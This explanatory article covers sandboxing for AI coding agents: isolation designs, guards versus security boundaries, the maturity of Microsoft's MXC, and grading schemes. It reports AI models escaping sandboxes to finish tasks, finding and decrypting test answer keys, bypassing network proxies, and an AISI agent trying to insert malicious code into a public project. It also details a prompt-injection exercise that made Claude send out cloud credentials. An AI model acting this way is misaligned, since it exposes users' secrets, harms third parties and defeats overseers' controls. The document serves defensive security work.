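# Judging the maturity of an AI agent sandbox: early-stage guards, independent security review and the evidence to ask for

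## What an agent sandbox is and what makes it a security boundary

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call online services. When an agent runs commands, developers usually confine it to a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, consume or contact. Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. Web browsers use them to contain the code that draws web pages, and cloud companies use them to run programs for customers who have no reason to trust one another. Sandboxes range from those that keep a well-behaved program from damaging files by accident to those that must contain a skilled attacker who already controls the code inside.

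When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug on a laptop, the agent reads the source code, edits files, runs tests and perhaps downloads a package. Without a sandbox, each of these commands runs under the developer's account and can do whatever the developer can do. The project folder may contain a settings file with database passwords and API keys (the secrets that programs use to log in to online services). Other files on the laptop may hold Git passwords in plain text, access keys for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, logins for Docker and Kubernetes, tokens for publishing packages, and private encryption keys. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running agents built on the company's Claude models, lists all of these as files to remove or clean before an agent gets even read-only access. The network connection matters just as much, because a command that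 can read a key and reach the internet can send the key anywhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states the general rule that code written by an agent can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers.

### The kernel and system calls

The host is the machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs. The kernel is the core program of the operating system and controls memory, disks, network hardware and the starting and stopping of every other program. Ordinary programs cannot access these directly, so to open a file or send data, a program makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel then checks whether the account running the program is allowed to do this. When the agent on the laptop runs a test suite, the kernel grants every call that the developer's account permits.

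Harmful code can make a permitted call, such as one that reads a key file, or it can exploit a bug in the kernel. Most kernels use C, which suits work close to the hardware but often leads to security flaws. A hostile program can trigger these flaws with malformed requests or with threads that race one another. gVisor's *Security Model*, part of the documentation of an isolation system described below, gives the example of Dirty Cow, a race condition in Linux. It gave an ordinary program control over a page of system memory, and an attacker with that control can often take over the rest of the machine. Kernel developers can readily fix such bugs once they know of them, but these bugs are still the most common route for an exploit.

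A sandbox's attack surface is the set of all interfaces through which sandboxed code can interact with anything outside the sandbox. An escape is when that code gains access to something the sandbox should have blocked. The designs below differ mainly in how much of the host kernel they leave exposed.

### Four kinds of isolation

**Restrictions on a process.** In the lightest design, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, but the kernel refuses more of their requests. Landlock does this on Linux. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process can, without administrator rights, give the kernel a list of the folders it may read or write and the network ports it may use. The kernel then denies other access of the same types. Every program the process starts inherits these limits, which can be tightened but never lifted. The network rules specify ports, not destinations,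 so a rule that lets an agent download a package from one website over the usual port for encrypted traffic also lets it reach every other website on that port. Agent developers therefore often add a proxy, which relays network traffic, with an egress allowlist, the list of destinations that sandboxed code may contact.

On a Mac, the corresponding mechanism is an interface that developers sometimes call Seatbelt, according to Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*. A process applies a policy to itself, the kernel checks each relevant system call against that policy early in handling the call, and a forbidden call fails with an error. According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), Apple considers this low-level interface deprecated and wants developers to use App Sandbox, a ready-made policy. Apple's *App Sandbox* says the policy is meant to contain the damage if an attacker compromises an app. Many large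 applications still use their own policies because App Sandbox is too rigid for them.

Linux tools often rely on bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in an empty file system and adds only the folders that the caller names. It can also give the command a private network with no outside connection. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux (Anthropic, *How we contain Claude across products*). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same pair. A developer running an agent on a laptop is therefore most likely to have this kind of isolation.

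Commands confined in this way still share the host kernel, so one exploitable kernel bug reachable through a permitted system call is enough for an escape. The developers of gVisor describe code in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a competing design to recommend, but they are right about the shared kernel. A bad configuration can also allow an escape. The maintainers of bubblewrap warn that anything the caller places inside the sandbox, such as a communication channel to the host's services, may become a way out.

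**Containers.** A container gives a program its own view of the file system, running processes and network. The Linux kernel creates these views with namespaces, limits memory and processor time with control groups, and can filter system calls with seccomp. bubblewrap uses some of the same features, so containers and restricted processes differ partly in how they are packaged. Salaün notes that namespaces were not designed for access control and that their complexity can itself cause security problems.

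A container also shares the host kernel, so one kernel bug can again let code out. The likelihood depends a good deal on the system-call filter, seccomp. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) call seccomp the most important isolation boundary that a Linux container has, and they show why a tight filter is hard to write. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 to run without problems. Filtering is hard for a coding agent because nobody knows in advance which compilers, test tools and packages it will run. Docker blocks about 44 system calls in containers by default. Anthropic rates the strength of containers as dependent on their setup, and rates the other three kinds "good" or "excellent".

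A userspace kernel runs on the host as an ordinary program and answers system calls in place of the host kernel. The usual example is gVisor, an open-source system. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux system-call interface in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. When a test inside the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it, and the request never reaches the host kernel. Other operations do need the host. For example, if one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the Sentry may make its own host system call to coordinate the two, but it never passes the sandboxed program's call through.

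gVisor still shares the host kernel, but only its Sentry makes requests to it, and a filter limits those requests. The Sentry cannot create network sockets on the host unless the operator turns on a host-networking mode. A companion process gives it access to the files that the configuration allows, and a setting called directfs determines whether it may also open files itself. To reach the host, an attacker must exploit the Sentry and then the host kernel, and according to gVisor's developers the two share no code. Pure computation runs at close to full speed in gVisor, but programs that open and close many files, such as software builds, can run 10 to 200 times slower in the worst cases, by Anthropic's figures.

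A **microVM** is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and use little memory. Like any virtual machine, it runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on virtual hardware. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest separate from the host, and a program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the disks and network cards the guest uses. Amazon Web Services built the microVM monitor Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs code from hundreds of thousands of customers on shared servers. A Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and has less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead.

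The design treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so sandboxed code may use all of that kernel's features and may even take it over. To escape, the code must find a flaw in the monitor or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker's developers kept the monitor small to leave little to attack. It has about 50,000 lines of code and emulates only a handful of devices, while QEMU, the general-purpose monitor that most comparable projects had used, has more than 1.4 million lines and supports more than 40 devices. A wrapper called the jailer confines the monitor and allows it 24 system calls, so an attacker who took over the monitor would still need a way past the jailer. The jailer does not confine KVM, which is part of the host kernel.

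gVisor's developers argue that virtual machines are not automatically the most secure of these four kinds, because the code that imitates hardware can be more complex than a system call, and bugs in it carry the same risks. All four kinds also share the physical processor with the host, which leaves room for side-channel attacks such as Spectre. These attacks infer secrets from the way the processor behaves, without making any forbidden system call. Both gVisor and Firecracker depend on the host's operator for much of the defense. Agache and colleagues recommend several measures, including switching off a processor feature that runs two threads on one core.

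Strong isolation doesn't restrict access that the configuration grants. If a developer runs an agent in a microVM and copies cloud keys into it, harmful code running there can use the keys without escaping the microVM.

### Where the harm can come from

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents into three sources. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless. A careless user might tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand.

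Model misbehavior means a harmful action that nobody asked for. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but they do not necessarily reduce this risk, because they are also better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid.

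The last source is outside attackers. They may attack the software around the agent in the conventional way, or they may use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a README file in a downloaded project. In practice the three sources overlap. For example, an attacker who deceives a user into giving the agent a bad instruction falls under two of them.

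A restriction on the environment works the same way against all three. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. Restrictions that depend on someone's judgment work less consistently across the three.

### Guards and security boundaries

A guard is a restriction that prevents accidents or discourages misuse but comes with no promise to stop an attacker. A security boundary is a separation that its maker intends to hold against a determined attacker, and the maker treats any breach of it as a vulnerability to fix.

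The most common guard on an agent is the approval prompt. Claude Code initially relied on little else. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Users could approve that many without being careless, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But within weeks of launch, Anthropic also noticed that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. It therefore used the operating system to enforce limits and let the agent work within them without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex, between a sandbox that the operating system enforces and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask.

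A guard can miss an attack that looks like routine work, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of the runs. That is too consistent to be bad luck, though a test of one prompt cannot give a general failure rate.

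The model's built-in defenses are designed to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, so they didn't help when the user had supplied the instruction. An approval prompt would have gone to the same deceived employee. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have protected the credentials, either a network control that blocks the transmission or a file restriction that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. Neither depends on judging anyone's intentions. Such limits can still let data out through a permitted destination, as happened with a network proxy that Anthropic had built itself.

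A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project and denies them network access. In the phishing case, those defaults would have left the credentials readable and blocked only the sending. The restrictions are also only as strong as the guard that can switch them off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply them, and a tired user can let a command run without them by clicking through an approval prompt.

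The term "security boundary" also refers to a vendor's commitment to address flaws. Microsoft sets out its commitment in its servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in October 2024. If a reported flaw in a supported version violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for a later version of Windows.

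The criteria name as boundaries AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications, and the separation between virtual machines under Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualization system. By default, a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft has named it as one. Ordinary Windows Server Containers are not boundaries because they share a kernel, and Microsoft tells customers who run mutually hostile workloads to use containers isolated by Hyper-V. User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a system-wide change, counts as a guard rather than a boundary. Microsoft classes it as a defense-in-depth feature, an extra layer that may have limitations by design, and does not plan to service bypasses of it.

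Such a commitment means that the maker regards any hole an outsider finds as a defect and that users can expect a repair. It does not prove that the boundary is strong. The commitment also has to come from whoever is responsible for the security model. bubblewrap's maintainers leave that model to whatever program calls their tool. When a flaw let a sandboxed application send input to the terminal that had launched it, they counted it as a vulnerability in Flatpak, the application system that had called bubblewrap, and not in bubblewrap. An agent product that calls bubblewrap is in Flatpak's position, so any promise that its sandbox will hold must come from the company behind the agent. Some makers of agent sandboxes expressly decline to make that promise.

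## What early-stage sandboxes offer and what they still lack

Microsoft declined to make that promise when it released a preview of its own agent sandbox on June 2, 2026. Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, is open-source software for running untrusted code on Windows, Linux and macOS. A developer writes one policy listing the files, network access and parts of the user interface that a program may use. MXC enforces the policy, usually with an isolation system that the computer already has. The preview was an early-stage sandbox, which is one that has working restrictions but lacks either a completed independent review or its maker's commitment to treat it as a security boundary.

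Microsoft's announcement, *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), presented containment as a way for agents to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. In the code repository, Microsoft more cautiously told developers that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It acknowledged that some policies its software generated were too permissive and said it would fix them before making MXC more widely available. It also invited security researchers to help.

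Developers could already use MXC in a finished product on the day of its preview. That day, GitHub (2026) announced sandboxes for Copilot, its coding agent, with the local version built on MXC. Copilot users who wanted to know how far to trust the local sandbox therefore had to check the status of MXC, which came from another project.

Microsoft removed the warning on October 6 and released version 1.0 the next day, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, personal notes on the project. The notes record no accompanying change to the isolation itself and still recommend treating MXC as a guard. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) also cautions developers against treating general availability as a security certification.

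That caution is sensible because Microsoft's servicing criteria count only named components as boundaries and were last revised before MXC. Withdrawing a warning does not commit Microsoft to treating MXC as a boundary, so a developer who needs that commitment should look for it in writing.

A warning like Microsoft's can refer to immature policy code around a sound mechanism, missing features, or too little review by outsiders. Each weakness calls for a different response from a developer.

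### Proven mechanisms under new policy code

MXC relies on other software for most of the isolation. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, MXC's lightest option uses mechanisms based on AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. All three are older than MXC, and Microsoft's criteria name AppContainer as a security boundary. Yet for four months Microsoft told developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary.

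The preview's source code helps explain how both can be true. Holmwood (2026) read the code two days after the release and described in *MXC Internals* how it turned a policy into restrictions. On Windows, MXC gives the program a new AppContainer identity, which starts with almost no access. It creates the process suspended and attaches restrictions before letting it run, so the program never executes an instruction without them. It also builds a fresh set of environment variables, so any API keys in the developer's session don't carry over. If the policy forbids a graphical interface, the kernel blocks the system calls that serve Windows graphics.

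The code that controlled access to files was less settled. On computers that supported it, MXC used a single Windows function to build the whole sandbox, but Microsoft still labeled that function experimental. On other computers, an ordinary build of MXC added an entry for the sandbox to the permission lists of the user's own files and folders.

The mechanism behind those permission lists is old and well understood. But MXC had to remove every entry afterwards, even if the program crashed, so it recorded its changes on disk and cleaned up leftovers at the next start. Because sandboxes with the same name shared an identity, a cleanup error could let a later run reach files outside its own policy, even though Windows enforced the permission lists exactly as written.

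Holmwood found a clearer case in an option that runs the agent under a separate Windows account. That account cannot see the user's folders, so MXC has to share the ones the agent needs. The Windows function for sharing a folder also shared everything beneath it, so a request to share the top of a drive would have exposed far more than anyone intended.

Microsoft's developers added a filter that silently dropped requests for drive roots and a few system folders. In their comments, they called it an emergency mitigation, listed alternative path spellings it would miss, and noted that the proper fix belonged in Windows. The separation between accounts was sound, but a mistaken request could have granted enough access to undo most of it.

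Developers could make a similar mistake with virtual machines by assuming that each run started on a clean one. One experimental option started a disposable copy of Windows under Hyper-V, and Microsoft also names Hyper-V's separation between virtual machines as a boundary. But MXC reused the same virtual machine for successive runs, so changes made by one script could affect the next even if nothing escaped from Hyper-V.

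The nono sandbox is a smaller example of the same combination. It confines agents with kernel restrictions, using Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, but in its early releases its developers called it early alpha software that had not yet had a security audit.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Landlock enforces the list of folders it receives but cannot check whether the list is sensible. Software like nono has to choose that list, apply it before the agent starts and handle whatever Landlock does not cover, such as allowing one website and blocking another on the same port. A bug in this new code can leave a key file readable even if the kernel has no flaw. The developers of FluidZero and of katosh's agent_sandbox also publish the limits of their sandboxes, and a developer should read such statements together with the name of the kernel feature each sandbox relies on.

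Developers can test for some of the problems in immature policy code. If they know which files an agent must never read, they can run a harmless program inside the sandbox and check whether it can open those files. The test has to use the same operating system and isolation option as the real deployment, because MXC converts one policy into quite different controls for each. CodeReport Global recommends testing the exact combination for this reason.

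MXC now also has an audit mode that helps developers write tighter policies. It records what a trusted tool uses and produces a Windows policy from the record. The mode turns the sandbox off while it records, so Microsoft warns developers never to use it on untrusted code.

### Missing features

In June, Microsoft said that MXC could not block named folders or filter network traffic by destination on Windows, and did not support a proxy on Macs. By October, Microsoft's documentation described a fuller set of controls, which *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* summarizes. The table compares some of the preview's limits with the position in October.

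| Control | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking named folders on Windows | Not supported | Enforced |
| Sending traffic through a proxy on Linux | Programs could ignore the proxy | Programs that ignore the proxy reach nothing |
| Listing permitted websites on Macs | The list had no effect, and all traffic could pass | MXC rejects the list and leaves the job to a proxy |
| Running code in a microVM | Experimental | Experimental |

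The change on Macs matters because developers now learn before the agent runs that their egress allowlist can't be enforced. In the preview, a developer could write an allowlist and get a sandbox that allowed every destination, because Seatbelt cannot filter by website name and MXC created the sandbox anyway. The later version still lacks this filtering, but it rejects the policy.

Developers can also close this gap on Apple's system. In a discussion of MXC on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox software uses the same Mac mechanism and supports lists of permitted domains. Anthropic's approach, like the one MXC's documentation now suggests, uses a proxy to enforce the list.

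The label "stable" is a poor guide to a sandbox's maturity. In June, Microsoft called three of MXC's isolation options stable, which meant developers could use them without turning on an experimental mode. The warning against relying on MXC still applied to those three. By August, Microsoft had also listed the Mac option as stable, in a version of the text that still carried the full warning.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that administrators will soon be able to impose their own restrictions on MXC's Windows process containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company computers. Until then, companies that want such restrictions depend more heavily on each agent's developer to write a good policy.

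Some published limits are deliberate choices rather than missing features. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex's standard profile lets commands read most files the user can read, including any that hold API keys. OpenAI chose this because compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine. The profile blocks network access, so a command can't upload what it reads. It also limits writing to the project and protects the folders that hold Git's data and Codex's own settings.

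OpenAI also describes a harm that these limits do not stop. An agent could alter a code-formatting package installed inside the project, and the user's editor might then run the altered package outside the sandbox. More time and testing will not remove this problem, because an agent that can write to a project can write something that a person later runs. This is a deliberate trade-off rather than a missing feature, so developers have to plan around it.

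### Missing outside scrutiny

An early sandbox may have good policy code and every feature on its list, yet still contain serious flaws that its developers missed. Outsiders find these flaws by reading the code and attacking the running software, then report them. The MXC preview received some of this scrutiny within days because most of its code was public.

Holmwood's study is useful but limited evidence. It documented how the preview built its isolation but did not try to establish whether the isolation held. It also could not fully examine the separate-account option, in which MXC relies on a Windows component to set how much power the agent's account has. Microsoft had not yet released that component, so nobody could judge the account's power from the public code.

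The Hacker News discussion in October brought MXC more attention. One commenter had almost no confidence in the code because the documentation looked to them like the work of a language model. Another claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. Others welcomed a consistent way to configure several sandboxes. Neither the criticism nor the praise shows how secure MXC is.

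A third commenter counted more changed lines in one month of MXC than in two or three years of runc, the program that starts most Linux containers. The count doesn't measure the quality of the changes, but it matters for outside review because, when software changes quickly, a reviewer who studies one version learns less about the version users will install a month later.

Adoption is a weak substitute too. GitHub made Copilot's local sandboxing generally available on October 7, and Clubic names OpenAI's Codex as another product with MXC support. Wide use tends to expose crashes and broken workflows because users notice them. But a sandbox that grants too much access causes no visible trouble until someone abuses it, so even thousands of users may never report the flaw. GitHub still describes Copilot's local sandbox as a lighter form of isolation, without a virtual machine or container.

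Developers who must use an early sandbox can find ways to rely on it less. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* quotes Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who argued in June that the containers' preview status made the agent's identity the central question. If containment fails, the damage depends largely on which account the agent uses and what that account can reach. An agent with a temporary key to one test database can do only limited damage even if it escapes.

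### How a project matures

A sandbox is easier to trust when its makers say what it should withstand and give outsiders reasons to test it. They usually start with a threat model, a statement of what the sandbox protects, from whom, and which attacks are out of scope. Without one, a researcher and a maintainer can disagree about whether a finding is a flaw. For example, a program that reads a file outside its project has escaped if the sandbox was supposed to hide that file, but in Codex's standard profile, OpenAI may have chosen to allow the read.

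Researchers then need a private way to report flaws, so that maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of them. gVisor's maintainers use a private mailing list for sensitive reports. MXC's repository already linked to a security policy in June, when Microsoft was still disclaiming any security boundary. That combination is reasonable for a preview, but researchers can't be sure whether Microsoft will treat a sandbox escape as a vulnerability or as another known weakness.

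Rules for issuing CVEs settle part of that question. A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability, and operators use them to find which of their machines need patching. If a project fixes a sandbox escape without issuing a CVE, an operator may see only an ordinary update and put it off.

gVisor's design shows why a project has to decide what deserves a CVE. A malformed request might crash the Sentry, the component that answers system calls, and harm only the sandbox that sent the request. A more serious bug might give an attacker control of the Sentry, but the attacker would still have to get past the host kernel. Another bug might expose a host file directly. Only the exposed file is an escape, yet an operator who runs code for strangers would also want to know about an attack that defeats one of two layers. When a project publishes its rules, operators can tell what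 a short list of CVEs means. The list may be short because researchers found few flaws or because the project counts only the worst ones.

Paying for reports of flaws gives skilled people a reason to look for them. Google did this for the V8 Sandbox, a protection inside its Chrome browser. V8 runs a web page's JavaScript, and attackers have often used its bugs to corrupt the memory of the process that displays the page. The V8 Sandbox confines V8's data to a reserved region of memory, so corruption there should not spread to the rest of the process. Chrome's older sandbox, which the operating system enforces, still surrounds the whole process.

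Samuel Groß of the V8 team described the project's progress in *The V8 Sandbox* in April 2024, almost three years after the first design document. The sandbox's unusually demanding threat model assumes that an attacker has already exploited a bug in V8 and can read and change anything inside the reserved region. Any corruption of memory outside the region counts as a failure. The developers also built a testing mode that gives researchers the same access from the start, so attacking the sandbox takes much less work because they don't have to find a new V8 bug first.

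In April 2024, Google announced that the V8 Sandbox was no longer experimental and added it to Chrome's reward program for vulnerability reports. By then, Chrome had shipped it by default on most 64-bit systems for about two years. Groß still described Chrome 123, then the current version, as a sort of beta release for the sandbox and listed problems to solve before the sandbox could become a strong security boundary.

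So Google was paying for reports of flaws in something it did not yet consider a strong boundary. This makes sense, because the reports help show what needs repair. But it also means that a reward program doesn't prove a sandbox has reached its goal. Developers can learn more from the threat model and the list of unsolved problems.

An independent security review adds to a reward program because qualified outsiders examine the software in a planned way, while a reward program depends on whoever chooses to take part. Some institutions require such a review. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source projects for running software in data centers, requires a third-party security review before a project can reach "graduated", the foundation's highest maturity level. The project must also have a clear process for reporting security problems and a written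 assessment of its own security.

The foundation calls its lowest level "sandbox", which refers to a project's stage of development, not to isolation. The foundation's rules bind only the projects it hosts, so they do not apply to MXC or gVisor. They are still a useful comparison for a developer judging a young agent sandbox, because they require outside review before a project counts as mature and do not accept popularity as a substitute.

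A stable release can come at almost any point in this process. MXC reached version 1.0 four months after its preview, and a patch release followed ten days later. With version 1.0, Microsoft committed to numbering releases so that developers can tell when an update might break their programs. That makes MXC easier to build on, but the commitment concerns compatibility, and developers still have to ask whether Microsoft will treat an escape as a vulnerability.

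## How strongly each restriction is enforced

A developer can learn a good deal about a sandbox before anyone attacks it, because the design determines which restrictions a hostile program could ignore and which it would have to break. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, announced in March 2026 by a programmer known online as georgebuilds, grades designs on this basis. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, each a different kind of restriction, and grades each layer separately.

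| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent's code from the host |
| Resource limits | How much processor time, memory and disk space the code can use |
| Filesystem | Which files it can read, change and delete |
| Network | What it can communicate with |
| Credentials | Which passwords and keys it can see |
| Action governance | Which operations it may perform with the access it has |
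| Observability | What record remains of its actions |

A strong restriction in one layer doesn't make up for a weak one in another. georgebuilds says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security.

Action governance, the least obvious layer, covers rules about what an operation means, such as letting an agent read a cloud database but not delete it. Approval prompts get no grade here because a person makes the decision and the sandbox enforces nothing.

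### The strength scale

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* grades the strength of each layer from 0 to 4 in its full scoring rules. The network layer has an example of every grade.

At 0, there is no enforcement, and the code can reach any address that the host can reach.

A grade of 1 means cooperative enforcement, which works only if the program complies. For example, many sandboxes set environment variables that tell programs to send their web traffic through a proxy. Package installers usually do so, but any program can ignore the variables and open its own connection. During a test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an agent bypass a proxy this way and connect directly to outside services.

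At grade 2, separate software enforces the rule. Code inside the sandbox cannot avoid the rule, but the operator can still change it. A proxy meets this grade if it receives all traffic regardless of each program's settings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses such a proxy in some of its sandboxes. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, common tools use the proxy without any setup, and traffic from programs that ignore the proxy settings still passes through it.

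A grade of 3 means that the kernel enforces the rule and nobody, including the operator, can loosen it during the session. Landlock and Seatbelt qualify. On the network layer, a kernel filter that blocks connections to any address outside a list also qualifies. The examples for this grade include ordinary Linux firewall rules, which an administrator can change at any time, so the line between 2 and 3 is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

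At grade 4, the resource is absent. Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing AI models, creates containers with no network access by default, so code inside has no connection to misuse. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a custom configuration replaces the default one entirely, including the line that removes the network. A user who writes one to change a memory limit and leaves out that line accidentally gives the container outbound internet access, and its network grade falls from 4 to 0.

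For compute isolation, plain containers score 2, gVisor 3 and microVMs 4. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* also ranks microVMs above gVisor. Still, "absent" overstates the isolation a microVM provides, because the virtual machine monitor and KVM can still be attacked. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found gVisor less exposed on one measure than three microVM-based products.

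Each layer also gets a grade from 0 to 3 for granularity, meaning how finely an operator can adjust the control. An on-off switch scores 1, a list of permitted or forbidden items scores 2, and rules that inspect the content of each request score 3. A control can be strong but coarse. Removing the network scores 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity, and it can't be used with an agent that has to download packages.

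Any "escape hatch", a mechanism for bypassing the restrictions, limits a layer's strength to 1, but this rule is hard to apply to coding agents. georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, files and network, even though a user can approve a command that then runs outside its sandbox. These scores are defensible if the rule covers only hatches that sandboxed code can open by itself. But then they apply only to commands that run inside the sandbox, and a developer has to ask separately how often commands run outside it.

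### A worked example: data theft

The taxonomy lists seven threats: data theft, malicious software packages, destruction of data or systems, movement into other systems, changes that outlast the sandbox, escape, and exhaustion of the host's resources. For each threat, it gives the layers that matter and the minimum strength each layer needs.

The sandbox addresses data theft if the filesystem, network and credentials layers each score at least 2. If only one or two do, the rating is "partial", and if none do, it is "not addressed".

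Suppose a sandbox shows an agent only the project folder, and the kernel enforces that limit. The sandbox scores 3 for files. It scores 2 for credentials because it passes along only approved environment variables, which keeps out most of the developer's keys. It scores 1 for the network because it relies on environment variables to send programs to the proxy that applies its egress allowlist.

Now the agent installs a package that contains a malicious script. The script can't read the cloud keys in the developer's home folder, but it can read a database password in the project's settings file. It bypasses the proxy by opening its own connection and sends the password to a server that isn't on the allowlist. With grades of 3, 1 and 2, the sandbox is rated only "partial" and fails to address data theft. The three grades average exactly 2, so a test based on the average would have passed it.

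The developer can fix the sandbox by having the host's kernel block every connection that the allowlist doesn't permit. This raises the network grade from 1 to 3, and the sandbox passes with grades of 3, 3 and 2. A proxy that no program can avoid would also be enough, since it scores 2. The allowlist can stay the same, because the only fault was that the script could bypass it.

Theft is still possible after a pass, because the script can send the password to any permitted website that accepts uploads. The strength grade measures how hard a rule is to bypass, and a strongly enforced rule can still permit too much.

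The test can also seem too strict. A sandbox with no network access scores 4 on that layer, but is still rated only "partial" if the agent can read every file and credential. Yet according to a checklist in the same taxonomy, disabling the network eliminates data theft in one step. OpenAI's standard profile for Codex similarly lets commands read most files but blocks their network access.

The stricter test is the better guide for a coding agent because the agent's work usually leaves the sandbox after the session. An agent without a network connection can still copy a key into the code it writes, and the developer may later publish that code. The checklist is right about theft during the session itself.

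### Combining products

No product that georgebuilds has scored covers all seven layers well, so the taxonomy grades a combination of products by the highest score at each layer. For example, E2B, which runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for compute isolation, resource limits and files, and 2 for the network. It scores only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. Warden, a tool that applies policies to agents, scores 2 for credentials. Together they score 4, 2 and 2 on the layers that matter for data theft, so the combination passes, although E2B alone would not.

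METR's experience shows that one product can weaken the other, which the rule assumes won't happen. METR's strict isolation level can run each part of a test in a Nitro Sandbox, a microVM on Amazon's virtualization system. The microVM lacks user namespaces, a kernel feature that both bubblewrap and the Chromium browser's built-in sandbox need, so neither works there.

The highest-grade rule would place an agent that uses bubblewrap inside a microVM, where the agent's sandboxed commands would fail. A user might then turn off the agent's own sandbox to get the work done, losing its file restrictions. METR recommends running such tasks on gVisor instead, which keeps the inner sandbox working but gives up the microVM.

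Combining products can also change who controls a restriction. An agent with an ordinary account on a laptop may be unable to turn off a network filter there. If a developer moves the same filter into a microVM and gives the agent administrator rights, the agent may be able to turn it off. The taxonomy partly accounts for this by scoring a restriction that depends on compute isolation no higher than the isolation itself. Restrictions that run outside the sandbox can score higher. For example, a proxy on another machine can add a key to each approved request, which keeps the key out of the sandbox even if code escapes to the host.

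Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested combinations by applying seven extra protections to each of five sandbox products, checking whether the product still ran, and recording how much effort each protection took. They chose not to merge their results into one score because operators care about different risks. A developer who combines two products should likewise test the combination, including the restrictions that each product enforced on its own.

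### AISI's separate grades

On August 7, 2025, AISI published tools for sandboxing tests of AI models, which may involve agents that try to attack other computers. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes AISI's accompanying protocol, which classifies isolation on three scales. Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation covers escape from the sandbox and damage to the machine running it. Network isolation covers contact with outside systems.

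The protocol helps a team choose enough isolation for a particular test, while georgebuilds set out to compare products. AISI's tools include ordinary containers for simpler tests and full virtual machines for high-risk ones. Technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the risk jointly decide on the protections for each test.

Host and network isolation need separate grades, as events at AISI in July 2026 show. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute examined 122 test runs and found 19 cases, in 10 of those runs, in which an agent took action involving real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent did this without escaping its sandbox, so a stronger barrier around the host would not have stopped it.

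The tooling scale covers internet access through tools, which georgebuilds's network grade can miss. In Inspect, the web search tool works outside the container, so an agent can search the web even if its container has no network. Some model providers also run search and code tools on their own servers. METR warns that a sandbox's network rules don't govern those tools and advises users to treat turning one on as granting network access. A container can therefore deserve its network grade of 4 while the agent still exchanges information with the internet.

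AISI's three scales are less useful for a developer worried about credentials, which have no scale of their own. METR's labels are simpler still, with only "standard" and "strict". At the strict level, a test starts only if all the controls can be applied, but users can make an exception for tests that need a graphics processor. The part of the test that uses the processor then runs in an ordinary container under strict network rules. The test is still labelled "strict", even though that part now shares the host's kernel.

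### What the grades leave out

The taxonomy ranks the evidence behind a grade, with hands-on testing first, followed by source code, official documentation, and inference from sources such as blog posts. georgebuilds had scored 26 products by the time of the announcement and marked the first version as pending community review. Nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than tests, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder.

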